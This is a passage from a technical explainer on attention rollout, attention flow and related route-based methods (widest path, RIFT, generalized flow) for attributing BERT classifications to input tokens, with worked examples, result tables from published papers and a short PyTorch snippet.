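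The order matters because swapping the factors in a matrix product generally changes the result. Multiplying the example's layers in the wrong order, $\hat A^{(1)} \hat A^{(2)}$, gives "not" .085 and "good" .2275. These numbers look as reasonable as the correct ones, and the row still sums to 1.

Published formulas multiply the layers in different orders. Abnar and Zuidema put the last layer on the left, as do two 2026 papers on the mathematics of rollout. Chefer and colleagues put the first layer on the left, but they number a network's layers from the output, so their formula is correct if the blocks follow the same numbering. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also puts layer 1 on the left and then takes the [CLS] row, but it numbers the layers from the input, so the printed order is wrong. The code may well differ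 from the formula, but it is worth checking because the paper reports that rollout matched experts' choice of biased words no better than chance in BERT-base. A formula with the first layer on the left can also be correct if its matrices have attending positions as columns, in which case the trace is a column of the product.

One can test the multiplication order in any implementation by setting every row of the last layer's matrix $\hat A$ to zero except the [CLS] row, then computing the trace again. Only that row can affect the prediction, so the correct order leaves the example's scores unchanged, while the wrong order changes them to .385, .035, .175 and .105, which sum to only .7.

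### How much the residual share matters

Abnar and Zuidema got their half from the normalisation, without measuring it in a model. Let $r$ be the residual share, so that each layer's matrix is $(1-r)A + rI$. For two layers the product is then

$$R = (1-r)^2 A^{(2)}A^{(1)} + r(1-r)\left(A^{(2)} + A^{(1)}\right) + r^2 I$$

The first term covers routes that go through attention twice, the middle term those that go through it once, and the last term the route that never leaves its position. For the example, the [CLS] row comes out as follows:

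| Residual share | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | .1300 | .3900 | .1600 | .3200 |
| **.2** | .2032 | .2816 | .1984 | .3168 |
| **.5** | .4075 | .1475 | .1900 | .2550 |
| **.8** | .7252 | .0476 | .1024 | .1248 |

Without the residual term, "not" scores more than twice as high as "good", but at a residual share of $r = .8$ the reverse is true. The two scores are equal when $.23(1-r) = .4r$, at $r \approx .37$. Raising the residual share favours "good" because "good" can reach [CLS] in one attention step, whereas most of the weight of "not" comes through "good" and needs two.

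So a user who picks .3 and a user who picks .5 will disagree about which word is more important, even for the same model and text. The example has no real classifier, so neither user is right or wrong. In a real model the share also varies from layer to layer, and researchers have since measured it in BERT.

### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a task where people know which word ought to matter. The model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", it should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained a small encoder with six layers, eight heads and hidden states of 128 numbers. It classified from a [CLS] token, as BERT does, and was right 96% of the time.

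For comparison, they used two sets of importance scores that don't come from attention. One came from blank-out, a deletion test that replaces each token in turn with an "unknown" token and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. The other came from input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in a token's vector. They computed the rank correlation between these scores and the [CLS] row of raw attention or rollout over 2,000 test sentences. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking of tokens, and 0 means no relation between the rankings.

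| | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blank-out: raw attention** | .69 | .10 | −.11 | −.09 | .20 | .29 |
| **Blank-out: rollout** | .32 | .38 | .51 | .62 | .70 | .71 |
| **Gradients: raw attention** | .53 | .16 | −.06 | .00 | .24 | .46 |
| **Gradients: rollout** | .22 | .27 | .39 | .47 | .53 | .54 |

The paper's main result is that rollout raises the correlation with blank-out at the final layer from .29, for raw attention, to .71. But raw attention in layer 1 already reaches .69, and its correlation with gradients is .53, compared with .54 for rollout. For this model, reading the [CLS] row of the first layer works about as well as multiplying all six layers. This makes some sense, because only layer 1's weights refer directly to the input tokens, but it weakens the case that the multiplication itself adds much.

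The low rollout score in layer 1 is also odd, because rollout differs from raw attention there only in the residual term, which raises the score of [CLS] and leaves the order of all other tokens unchanged. The drop from .69 to .32 must therefore come from moving [CLS] up the ranking. Abnar and Zuidema observe that the residual connections fade in higher layers of the rollout, so part of the steady rise from .32 to .71 may just come from [CLS] losing this added score.

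In one example sentence about an "article" on "systems", which the model classified correctly, rollout gave fairly high weight to both nouns, including the one the model should have ignored. In a sentence the model misclassified, rollout highlighted a noun that was not the verb's subject, and changing that noun from plural to singular reversed the prediction. Such a trace is useful for debugging, though this is one case.

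Rollout agrees much less with input gradients on a pre-trained model. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients for 100 samples, using a DistilBERT fine-tuned on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. At the final layer, the correlation was .09 for raw attention and .13 for rollout, each with a spread of about .2 between samples. The same comparison on the small model gave .46 and .54. Rollout is slightly ahead on both models, but a correlation of .13 is close to none, and the DistilBERT test is the one that most resembles tracing a BERT sentiment classifier. They did not report blank-out scores for DistilBERT, so it is unclear how much of the low correlation is due to rollout and how much to using gradients as the measure. Attention flow, their other proposed method, did about as badly on DistilBERT.

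Chefer and colleagues also object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and that, because all its terms are positive, it can't distinguish a word that supported the prediction from one that counted against it. They add that its scores are the same whichever class one wants to explain.

### What depth does to the product

Suppose that the example's two layers repeat six times, to make a model as deep as BERT-base. With a residual share of .5, the full product is then:

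| Trace from | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | .13 | .27 | .19 | .41 |
| **not** | .13 | .28 | .19 | .40 |
| **good** | .13 | .28 | .19 | .40 |
| **[SEP]** | .13 | .26 | .18 | .43 |

The rows are now almost the same, so a trace from [CLS] hardly differs from a trace from any other position. Each multiplication replaces every row with a weighted average of rows, and repeated averaging removes the differences between them. The result shows which tokens attract attention in general, with [SEP] first. The ranking of the two words has also flipped again, with "not" ahead.

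The residual connection slows this down, but at a share of .5 it doesn't slow it much. The route that stays at [CLS] through all twelve layers keeps a weight of only $0.5^{12}$, about .0002. At a share of .8 it keeps about .07. More generally, the residual share determines how many attention steps a typical route contains:

| Attention steps in 12 layers | Weight at share .5 | Weight at share .8 |
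|---|---|---|
| **0** | .0002 | .069 |
| **1** | .003 | .206 |
| **2** | .016 | .283 |
| **3** | .054 | .236 |
| **4 or more** | .927 | .205 |

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, split rollout up in this way, grouping its $2^N$ combinations of attention and residual steps over $N$ layers by the number of attention steps. They had noticed that rollouts of different texts looked alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens, and suspected that routes with many attention steps were the cause. To test how much information each group retains, they trained a separate network to infer a sentence's grammatical structure from the attention scores alone. With BERT-base, it linked 81.3% of words to the correct parent word using one-step routes, 72.9% using two-step routes, 66.4% using three-step routes and 46.2% using the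 full rollout. A trace that loses this much grammatical detail is unlikely to be precise about the reasons for a classification, though the test measured only grammar.

*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for products of attention matrices sampled from trained Transformers, without the residual term. The rows of the product came closer to being identical, up to scale, as more matrices were multiplied together.

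Two papers from 2026 study the convergence of rollout mathematically. Both use the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix. It is 1 if those rows have no overlap and 0 if all rows are identical. In the example it is .59 after two layers and about .04 after twelve. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, prove that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the average row. They then trained encoders with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 measurements, mostly of substances in the blood, and averaged the rollouts over the test set:

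| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | $0.5^{\text{layers}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | .17 | .125 |
| **7** | .012 | .0078 |
| **11** | .00076 | .00049 |
| **20** | .0000015 | .00000095 |

The last column, which is not in their paper, helps explain the decay. If every position in a layer attended identically, only the direct residual path would keep the rows different, and the coefficient would be exactly $0.5^{\text{layers}}$. The measured values are less than twice that at every depth they tried, so the speed of convergence in these models comes largely from assuming that the residual connection carries half the weight. If its share were .8, the coefficient for identical attention would still be about .01 at 20 layers. Prediction accuracy hardly changed with depth, so whatever the rollout's convergence reflects, it did no visible harm to the models.

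Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, found slower convergence in DINOv2, a family of image encoders. Two 12-layer models had coefficients of .093 and .075, hundreds of times higher than $0.5^{12}$, and a 24-layer model had .0022. The rollout implies that the 24-layer model gives all parts of an image nearly the same representation, but its features are good enough to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel. Rola concludes that something outside the rollout must keep the representations distinct, such as the value vectors, the feed-forward blocks, the normalisation or the real residual weights.

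For text encoders, Rola tested single layers of DistilBERT and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, on 512 Wikipedia passages to see whether the residual half fully preserves its part of the difference between the two most dissimilar rows. Among ordinary words, it did in 6,125 of 6,144 cases for RoBERTa and all 3,072 for DistilBERT. With the special tokens included, this fell to 90% for RoBERTa and 97% for DistilBERT. The rows can still converge when the layers are multiplied, even if each layer passes this test. In DINOv2 almost every layer passed, but the coefficient of the whole rollout was still 5 to 30 times smaller than expected from the single-layer figures. Checking whether a BERT trace has converged therefore requires computing the full matrix $R$ for the text and comparing its [CLS] row with the others. If they are nearly equal, the trace is hardly specific to [CLS].

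The product can also connect positions that no single layer connects. *Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) examines a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and keeps only the strongest attention weights in each layer. The paper found that about 48% of the rollout's weight between different positions lay on pairs that the model had cut. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because information can travel between positions indirectly. But these connections shifted the trace from skin towards the background, and a corrected version of rollout put more weight on skin than the original did in all 141 clips.

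### Giving heads different weights

Most recent variants replace the plain average over heads. In the earlier example, where a link has a weight of .6 in one head and .02 in each of the other eleven, giving the first head half of the total head weight raises the link's combined weight from .068 to .31. As long as the head weights are positive and sum to 1, the rows of the combined matrix still sum to 1 and the rest of the method works as before.

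The difficulty is choosing the head weights. *GMAR* (2025), a variant for image models, derives them from gradients, on the grounds that averaging dilutes important heads with unimportant ones. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each head by multiplying each attention weight by the size of the gradient at the attended position and summing the results. It drops heads that score below a set fraction of the highest score in their layer, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns a coefficient for each head by deleting random sets of tokens and measuring how a model's generated text changes. It found that plain averages over heads and layers can be quite inaccurate. Training requires many deletions, but the method can then score a new text from the attention weights alone.

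*EEGChaT* (2025), which selects channels in recordings from electrodes in the brain, computes a separate rollout for each head number instead of averaging the heads. It multiplies the attention matrices of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on, on the hypothesis that heads with the same number learn related features. This is hard to justify for BERT because $W^O$ mixes the heads of each layer, so head 5 of layer 11 has no special connection to head 5 of layer 12 in the architecture.

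To study one head while accounting for this mixing, Abnar and Zuidema suggest using that head's matrix only in the layer of interest and the combined heads in all the layers below it. For the last layer of BERT-base, this gives twelve traces from [CLS], one per head, and their average is the ordinary rollout.

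## Treating attention weights as capacities or as single routes

Rollout multiplies the weights along each route and adds the products, which puts "good" slightly ahead of "not" in the two-layer example. In the paper that introduced rollout, Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could pass between [CLS] and an input token. Other researchers score a token by its best single route alone. These methods can rank the tokens differently from rollout even on the same attention graph.

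### Maximum flow from [CLS]

Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout, which averages the heads and gives the residual connection half the weight. It treats each link's weight as a capacity, the most flow that link can carry. At every position between the start and the end, the flow coming in must equal the flow going out. A token's score is the largest total flow possible between the final [CLS] and that token.

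A route can carry no more than its narrowest link. With two layers, each route has two links of its own, so the maximum flow is just the sum of these bottlenecks:

| Position between the layers | to [CLS] | to not | to good | to [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** (.55) | .55 | .05 | .05 | .20 |
| **not** (.05) | .05 | .05 | .05 | .05 |
| **good** (.25) | .05 | .25 | .25 | .05 |
| **[SEP]** (.15) | .05 | .05 | .05 | .15 |
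| **Maximum flow** | .70 | .40 | .40 | .45 |

With three or more layers, routes share links, so adding up their bottlenecks would count the shared capacity twice. The general case therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

"Not" and "good" tie because of the third row. The link from [CLS] to the position of "good" has a capacity of .25. From there, the link to "not" has a capacity of .30 and the link to "good" has .60. Both can carry the full .25, so the extra capacity of the link to "good" makes no difference. The method also computes each token's score separately, with the whole network available to that token, so the four scores add up to 1.95 rather than 1. Flow therefore gives credit to every token whose links have enough capacity.

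The tie holds for any residual share above about .23, while rollout's ranking of the two words flips at about .37. Flow is less sensitive to the assumed residual share here, but only because it gives both words the same score.

The problem gets worse with more layers. A flow can't exceed the total capacity leaving [CLS], which is 1, or the total capacity entering the input token in layer 1, which is .85 for [CLS], 1.15 for "not", .80 for "good" and 1.20 for [SEP]. If the example's two layers repeat six times, the scores are .85, 1, .80 and 1, the smaller of the two limits for each token. The weights above layer 1 then have no effect on the ranking, even though they determine what the classifier receives.

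### How well flow does in tests

In Abnar and Zuidema's singular-or-plural task, flow from the last layer correlated at .70 with blank-out scores, against .71 for rollout, and at .61 with input gradients, against .54 for rollout. On the DistilBERT sentiment model, flow's correlation with gradients was only .14, barely above rollout's .13. At the last layer, then, only the gradient scores on the singular-or-plural task support Abnar and Zuidema's conclusion that flow is more reliable than rollout. Flow's correlation with blank-out scores did reach .70 by layer 3 and stayed there, as one would expect if the upper layers rarely limit the flow.

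*Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT's attention flow with eye-tracking records of 12 people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. Attention flow followed the readers' fixation times much better than average last-layer attention did. Starting the flow from an early, middle or late layer made little difference, and neither did fine-tuning BERT. On the film reviews, the flow scores had an average entropy of 3.57 bits out of a possible 4.09, about as spread out as equal scores on 12 of 17 tokens. Average last-layer attention had an entropy of 2.37 bits, about as spread out as equal scores on 5 tokens.

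Brandl and colleagues then fed tokens to fine-tuned BERT models in order of importance and measured the probability of the correct label. The useful tokens came later when ranked by flow than when ranked by scores from two small networks trained only for the task. Brandl and colleagues conclude that more spread-out scores tend to be less faithful. The small networks also used a different attribution method, so spread may not fully explain the difference, but a trace that resembles human reading was clearly not the best guide to which tokens mattered for BERT's classification.

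*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) shows that flow can miss a token that changes the classification. A RoBERTa sentiment model assigned a probability of .89 to the negative class for the sentence "John is a good killer". Adding a smiling emoji cut this to .10 and made the positive class the most likely, but flow still gave "killer" the highest score of any ordinary token and the emoji a low one. Computing flow for each head separately gave the emoji a flow of 1.0 in some heads, so averaging the heads had hidden it.

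### What the computation costs

Abnar and Zuidema report that flow takes $O(d^2 n^4)$ computation for depth $d$ and $n$ tokens, while rollout takes $O(d n^2)$. The graph has $dn^2$ links, so the computation for flow grows with the square of the number of links. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for this reason. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) needed about 73 seconds to compute flow for every token of a prompt of up to about 300 tokens, and 0.1 milliseconds to compute rollout. *FlowPrune* (2025) speeds up the flow calculation by first removing weak links and unimportant layers. It reports close agreement with the full flow on LLaMA, a decoder, and LLaVA, a related model that also takes images.

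### The link to Shapley values

Attention flow owes some of its standing to a result from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player's share is the amount they add to the payoff when they join, averaged over every order in which the players could join. This is the only division that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions. For example, a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing, and two players who always make the same difference must get equal shares.

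Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that attention flows are Shapley values if the players all come from one layer, such as the input tokens. In their game, the payoff of a group of tokens is the total flow through them, taken from a single flow computed for the whole network. Adding a token to any group therefore raises the payoff by that token's own flow, which is its Shapley value.

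This game doesn't depend on the predicted class, and the model never runs with a token removed. A Shapley value of the prediction would use the probability of the class as the payoff. Calculating it exactly would require the model's output for every subset of tokens, which means 2,048 outputs for the eleven-token review and over a million for 20 tokens.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the result holds only for total flow, which they say reflects the model's confidence but not whether the model is correct. In a trace from [CLS], total flow probably doesn't reflect confidence either, because the capacities leaving each position sum to 1. The largest total flow from [CLS] to all the input tokens together is therefore 1 for every text and every prediction.

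The proof also has a gap, because a network usually has many maximum flows. In the example, every flow with a total of 1 sends .25 through the position of "good". All of that can continue to "not", or all of it to "good". "Not" and "good" can each score anything from 0 to .40, depending on which solution the algorithm returns. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that zero flow from a token in some layer means the model has already extracted the token's information about the label. But a zero may only reflect which maximum flow the algorithm returned.

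Metzger and colleagues found a related problem, which is that tokens in one layer may have to share limited capacity further along. If two tokens each have a link of .5 to the same position, and the only link onward from there is also .5, then the two together can send no more than either could alone. The amount one token adds to the total therefore depends on whether the other is already included.

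They avoid this by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This makes the flows Shapley values, but Metzger and colleagues call the correspondence trivial. Any scores, even random numbers, are Shapley values when a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, so the fact that the flows are Shapley values is no evidence that a trace is faithful.

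### Generalized attention flow

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, keep the single flow but make its solution unique. They built each network in two equivalent forms, with the links pointing in opposite directions, and ordinary maximum flow gave different token scores for every sentence they tried. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the optimisation:

$$-\mu \sum_e \big(\log f_e + \log (u_e - f_e)\big)$$

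Here $f_e$ is the flow on link $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The penalty grows without limit as a link gets close to empty or full, which leaves exactly one best solution. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. But the payoff is still the total flow, so they aren't Shapley values of the prediction either.

The other change is to the capacities. One version uses the average attention weights. Another uses the gradients of the class score with respect to those weights, which makes the trace specific to a class, and a third uses the product of weight and gradient. The gradient versions set negative values to zero before averaging the heads. None of the three includes a residual term.

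Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the versions on BERT-base models fine-tuned for five classification datasets. They masked the highest-scoring 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90% of tokens, and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability. A larger drop means the method found tokens that mattered more to the prediction.

| | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw attention** | .348 | .329 | .383 | .353 | .301 |
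| **Rollout** | .322 | .354 | .260 | .304 | .249 |
| **Flow: attention** | .371 | .313 | .398 | .388 | .352 |
| **Flow: gradients** | .412 | .491 | .396 | .421 | .366 |
| **Flow: attention × gradients** | .427 | .498 | .429 | .439 | .398 |
| **Best of nine other methods** | .405 | .371 | .443 | .434 | .393 |

Flow with plain attention weights beats rollout on four of the five datasets, but at least one other method beats it on each of the five. The product version comes first on every dataset except Yelp. Its lead is large on IMDB and very small on Amazon and AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht attribute the Yelp result to slang and typing errors but did not test this. They also measured how far masking lowered the model's accuracy, and the product version's lead mostly disappears on that measure. On Amazon, the product version left accuracy at .67, while one of the older methods lowered it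 to .62.

Part of the gain from gradients may come from where the flow starts. With plain attention, flow passes through every row of the last layer, including those that can't affect the prediction. With gradients, those rows have a capacity of zero, because the class score doesn't depend on them. Metzger and colleagues solve the same problem for classifiers by connecting only the final [CLS] state to the end of the network. Comparing the three versions with that restriction would show how much the gradients add within the network.

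### Scoring by the best route

Keeping only one route per token also avoids overlapping routes. Each token's score is then the narrowest link on its best route, which Jin and colleagues call the widest path. The entry thresholds from the strongest-link trace were scores of this kind, but without the residual connection.

Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023), in *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, instead choose the route with the largest product of weights. They find it with a standard shortest-path algorithm by giving each link the length $-\log a$, where $a$ is its weight. Their model is an encoder whose inputs are groups of table columns rather than words. To avoid averaging heads, they first train a single-head model to imitate the original.

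On average, at least one of their two best groups was also among another explanation method's two best in more than 75% of samples. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because two of their three datasets had only four and five groups, where two random pairs share at least one group 83% and 70% of the time. They did not measure how altering a group changed the prediction.

RIFT, the method of Jin and colleagues, treats a weight as an electrical conductance, so that its inverse is a resistance. It adds up the resistances along a route and scores each token by its route of least resistance:

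$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_{P} \sum_{e \in P} 1/c_e}$$

where $P$ runs over the routes from token $s$ to the answer position and $c_e$ is the weight of link $e$, with the residual included. In the example, the best route to "good" goes through its own position and has a resistance of 1/.25 + 1/.60 = 5.67, which gives a score of .176. The best route to "not" also goes through "good". Its resistance is 1/.25 + 1/.30 = 7.33, for a score of .136.

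| | [CLS] | not | good | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rollout** | .408 | .148 | .190 | .255 |
| **Attention flow** | .700 | .400 | .400 | .450 |
| **Widest path** | .550 | .250 | .250 | .200 |
| **Largest product** | .385 | .075 | .150 | .128 |
| **RIFT** | .308 | .136 | .176 | .147 |

RIFT breaks the tie because it counts every link on the route, not only the narrowest. A weak link still dominates the total resistance, since a weight of .01 adds 100 to it. For [SEP], RIFT's route goes through [CLS] between the layers, while the route with the largest product stays at [SEP]. Like rollout, RIFT depends on the residual share, and it ranks "not" above "good" when that share is below about .29.

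The calculation needs one pass down through the layers. With `M` as the averaged attention matrices from the rollout code, a version for BERT is:

```python
C = 0.5 * M + 0.5 * torch.eye(M.shape[-1])
cost = torch.full((M.shape[-1],), float("inf"))
cost[0] = 0.0                     # start at [CLS]
for layer in C.flip(0):           # last layer first
    cost = (1 / layer + cost[:, None]).min(dim=0).values
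score = 1 / cost
```

### RIFT's results on decoders

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on four decoders with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2. Of the 576 held-out prompts, 448 were artificial lookup tasks. A typical task listed records such as "river: M" among unrelated prose and asked for the letter paired with a key. The other 128 prompts asked for a word from a Wikipedia paragraph.

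In each prompt they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice with a random token of the same kind. They took the average size of the change in the model's score for the answer as the token's true influence. They had fixed the test and its decision rule before computing these effects.

RIFT's average rank correlation with the replacement effects was between .52 and .68 across nine sets of prompts, while rollout, attention flow and simple distance from the answer never got above .37. The effects are noisy, since two different replacements of the same token agreed at only .59 to .71. The widest path tied with RIFT in four of the nine sets, so most of RIFT's advantage seems to come from using a single route rather than from adding resistances.

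Much of RIFT's correlation comes from separating the tokens that hold the answer from the filler. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records had a correlation of .65 to .70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation fell to between .19 and .33. RIFT did better on the Wikipedia questions, where it beat the equivalent marker and had a correlation of .42 to .44 among the remaining words.

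### Why the position bias does not carry over to BERT

Attention flow did especially badly in these tests because it mostly measured position. In the Qwen3 models, it ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. The reason is that a decoder's causal mask blocks attention to later tokens, so a route from an input token to the answer position can move forward or stay in place, but never go back. For a token $m$ positions before the answer, in a model with $L$ layers, the number of routes is

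$$\binom{m + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

With 28 layers, the token just before the answer has 28 routes to it, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. Jin and colleagues prove that if all links are equally strong, flow and rollout scores both increase with a token's distance from the answer, while RIFT gives every token the same score. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that their methods would favour early tokens in decoders, and Metzger and colleagues added a correction for flow. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions.

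BERT has no causal mask, so in a 20-token text each input token has the same number of routes to the final [CLS] state, $20^{11}$, whatever its position. If all links were equally strong, flow and rollout would give every token the same score, as RIFT does. Flow and rollout can still favour tokens that attract attention everywhere, such as [SEP], but not because those tokens have more routes.

RIFT's large lead over rollout and flow on decoders is therefore no reason to expect the same lead on BERT, where nobody has tested it yet. The tasks may also have suited RIFT. Each answer was a single token, and in at least 94% of the prompts in every set, the best route from the token that held the answer reached the answer position in one jump. A sentiment label can depend on several words together, as with "not good", and a score based on one route per word doesn't show how the words combine.

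## How far a deep hidden state still stands for its word

All the tracing methods so far label each position in a deep layer with the input token at that position. In the two-layer example, a single layer mixes "not" into the state labelled "good", and in BERT-base the inputs to the last layer have already been through eleven layers of such mixing. Experiments on BERT show that a deep state usually retains enough information to identify its word, but that most of the influence on it came from other words.

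### Recovering the word from the state

Brunner and colleagues call a hidden state identifiable if some function can map it back to the input vector of its own token. They ran 408 sentence pairs from the MRPC paraphrase task through the pre-trained BERT-base and trained a separate function for each layer to do this mapping. They counted a success when the function's output was closer to the right token's input vector than to that of any other token in the same text. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

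A linear map recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer, using the angle between vectors to measure nearness. Without a map, nearest-neighbor lookup worked well up to layer 4 and then got steadily worse. Deep states therefore still contain the word, but in a different form. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on layer 12 worked even better on most earlier layers.

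The input vectors in this test include the position vector, so a map could partly succeed by recovering the position instead of the word. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because earlier research found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) compared each hidden state of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews with the whole vocabulary, without training a map. In one negative review, the state at "ashamed" stayed closest to "ashamed" through layer 9. At layer 10, the closest token was [SEP], with "ashamed" second. At layer 12, the five closest were [SEP], "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive". By then, many other positions in the review had become closest to "scenery".

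This result comes from a single review, and a trained map might have recovered words that the direct lookup missed, so it doesn't contradict the 93%. But it means you can't read the last layers of a fine-tuned classifier by looking up the nearest word.

Brunner and colleagues also tried to match each state to the one directly below it, without a trained map, in models fine-tuned for MRPC and for judging grammaticality. Fine-tuning made matching much harder in the last layer when they compared states by ordinary distance, but had much less effect when they compared them by angle. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly leaves token identity intact, though the test compares only adjacent layers and doesn't trace states all the way back to the input.

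### How much of the state comes from the word

To measure mixing, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to a hidden state. Write $x_i$ for the input vector of token $i$ and $e^l_j$ for the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$. The contribution of the token to the state is

$$c^l_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e^l_j / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

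The derivative is a 768-by-768 table showing how each number in the state responds to a small change in each number of the input vector. The norm reduces the table to a single number, and the division makes the contributions to one state sum to 1. The gradient runs through the whole network, so it includes the effects of the value vectors, the residual connections, the feed-forward blocks and the word's influence on the attention weights.

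On the same 408 pairs, the contribution of a position's own token fell with every layer:

| After layer | Median contribution of own token | Positions where another token contributes most |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30.6% | 0% |
| **6** | 14.4% | 18% |
| **12** | 10.7% | 30% |

The median contribution of 10.7% is small, but it is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens, which is 1.7%. If all positions drew on the input in the same proportions, each position's own token would contribute 1.7% on average. BERT therefore keeps its positions more distinct than is implied by rollout, whose rows become nearly identical over many layers.

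In the two-layer example, Hidden Token Attribution gives the same numbers as rollout if value vectors pass on unchanged, the attention weights are fixed, and the residual share is .5. At the position of "good", the word's own contribution falls from .60 after one layer to .44 after two. After six repeats of the two layers, it is .19, less than the contribution of either "not" or [SEP].

In the real model, most of the added context comes from nearby words. The closest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, although the share from distant words grows in later layers. The exception is [CLS], which in the pre-trained model draws mainly on the tokens around the first [SEP], especially those directly before and after it. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to the training task of predicting whether one passage follows another, since the join between the passages is informative for that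 task. This is another reason to trace the fine-tuned model rather than the pre-trained one.

### Why both findings can hold

The two experiments measure different things. Recovering a token only requires distinguishing it from the other tokens in the text, which takes little information. A state of 768 numbers can hold that information along with a good deal of context, and a linear map can pick out the directions that identify the word and ignore the rest. The contribution measure instead counts every way the state responds to the input.

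BERT's design probably helps to keep a word separate from its context within a hidden state. The residual connection adds a position's own vector without multiplying it by a matrix, whereas attention multiplies the vectors from other positions by $W^V$ and $W^O$ before adding them. The word and its context can therefore end up in different directions. Brunner and colleagues say that a state can gather context and still keep the essence of its word, but they don't offer this explanation and leave the details to further research.

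In their results, the share of positions where another token contributed most was higher at every layer than the share where the map failed to identify the original token. So the map often recovered a word even where another word had contributed more to the state. Recovering a neighbouring word from the same state worked much less well.

The papers by DeRose and colleagues and by Brunner and colleagues mostly agree on whether a deep hidden state keeps the identity of its word. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of tokens from the last layer on MRPC. DeRose and colleagues, however, cited them as claiming that states in the last few layers lose the identity of their words. They thought their own MRPC cases, which had deep-layer links to the phrases that distinguish two sentences, contradicted that work.

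The attention links are also weaker evidence for this than the recovery test. A link to the position of "solid chance to" shows that a head gave weight to the states there, but not what those states contained. The case against word labels depends on how much context the states had absorbed, which DeRose and colleagues never measured. They do warn elsewhere in the paper that a word's identity is likely to get lost along a path of many layers.

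### Attention to a position and attention to a word

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) measured how misleading the labels become. They ran 1,800 examples from MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, through the pre-trained BERT-base. They limited the texts to 64 tokens because, in longer ones, different attention weights can produce the same output. For each head, they compared the attention weights with how much each hidden state from the layer below contributed to the head's output, and with how much each original input token contributed.

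The match with the layer below was close, with correlations above .85 for 90% of heads and above .7 for all but two. This is expected, since a head only mixes the states below it, but it confirms that the gradient measure works.

The correlation with the input tokens was below .5 for most heads after four layers, and the median across heads was below .25 in the last four layers. A trace from [CLS] starts in these last layers, so the first weights it uses are the least informative about the words in their column labels.

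Treating a deep hidden state as its original word can change the conclusions drawn from attention weights. The heads attend mostly to earlier tokens in the early layers and to later tokens in the later layers. The input words on both sides contribute much more evenly than this, because the states to the right already contain information from words on the left. Someone reading only the weights of layer 10 might wrongly conclude that BERT is now collecting information mostly from the words to the right.

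Pascual and colleagues found that in the first four layers, where a head attended only within one of the two sentences, the contributions from the input also stayed within that sentence. They no longer saw this pattern in later layers. A label such as "somewhere in the second sentence" may therefore still be right for an early layer, but it isn't reliable for a late one.

### Where [CLS] collects its evidence

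In the fine-tuned models that researchers have examined, the evidence reaches [CLS] in the late layers. These problems would matter less if it arrived in the early layers, where each hidden state still consists largely of its own word.

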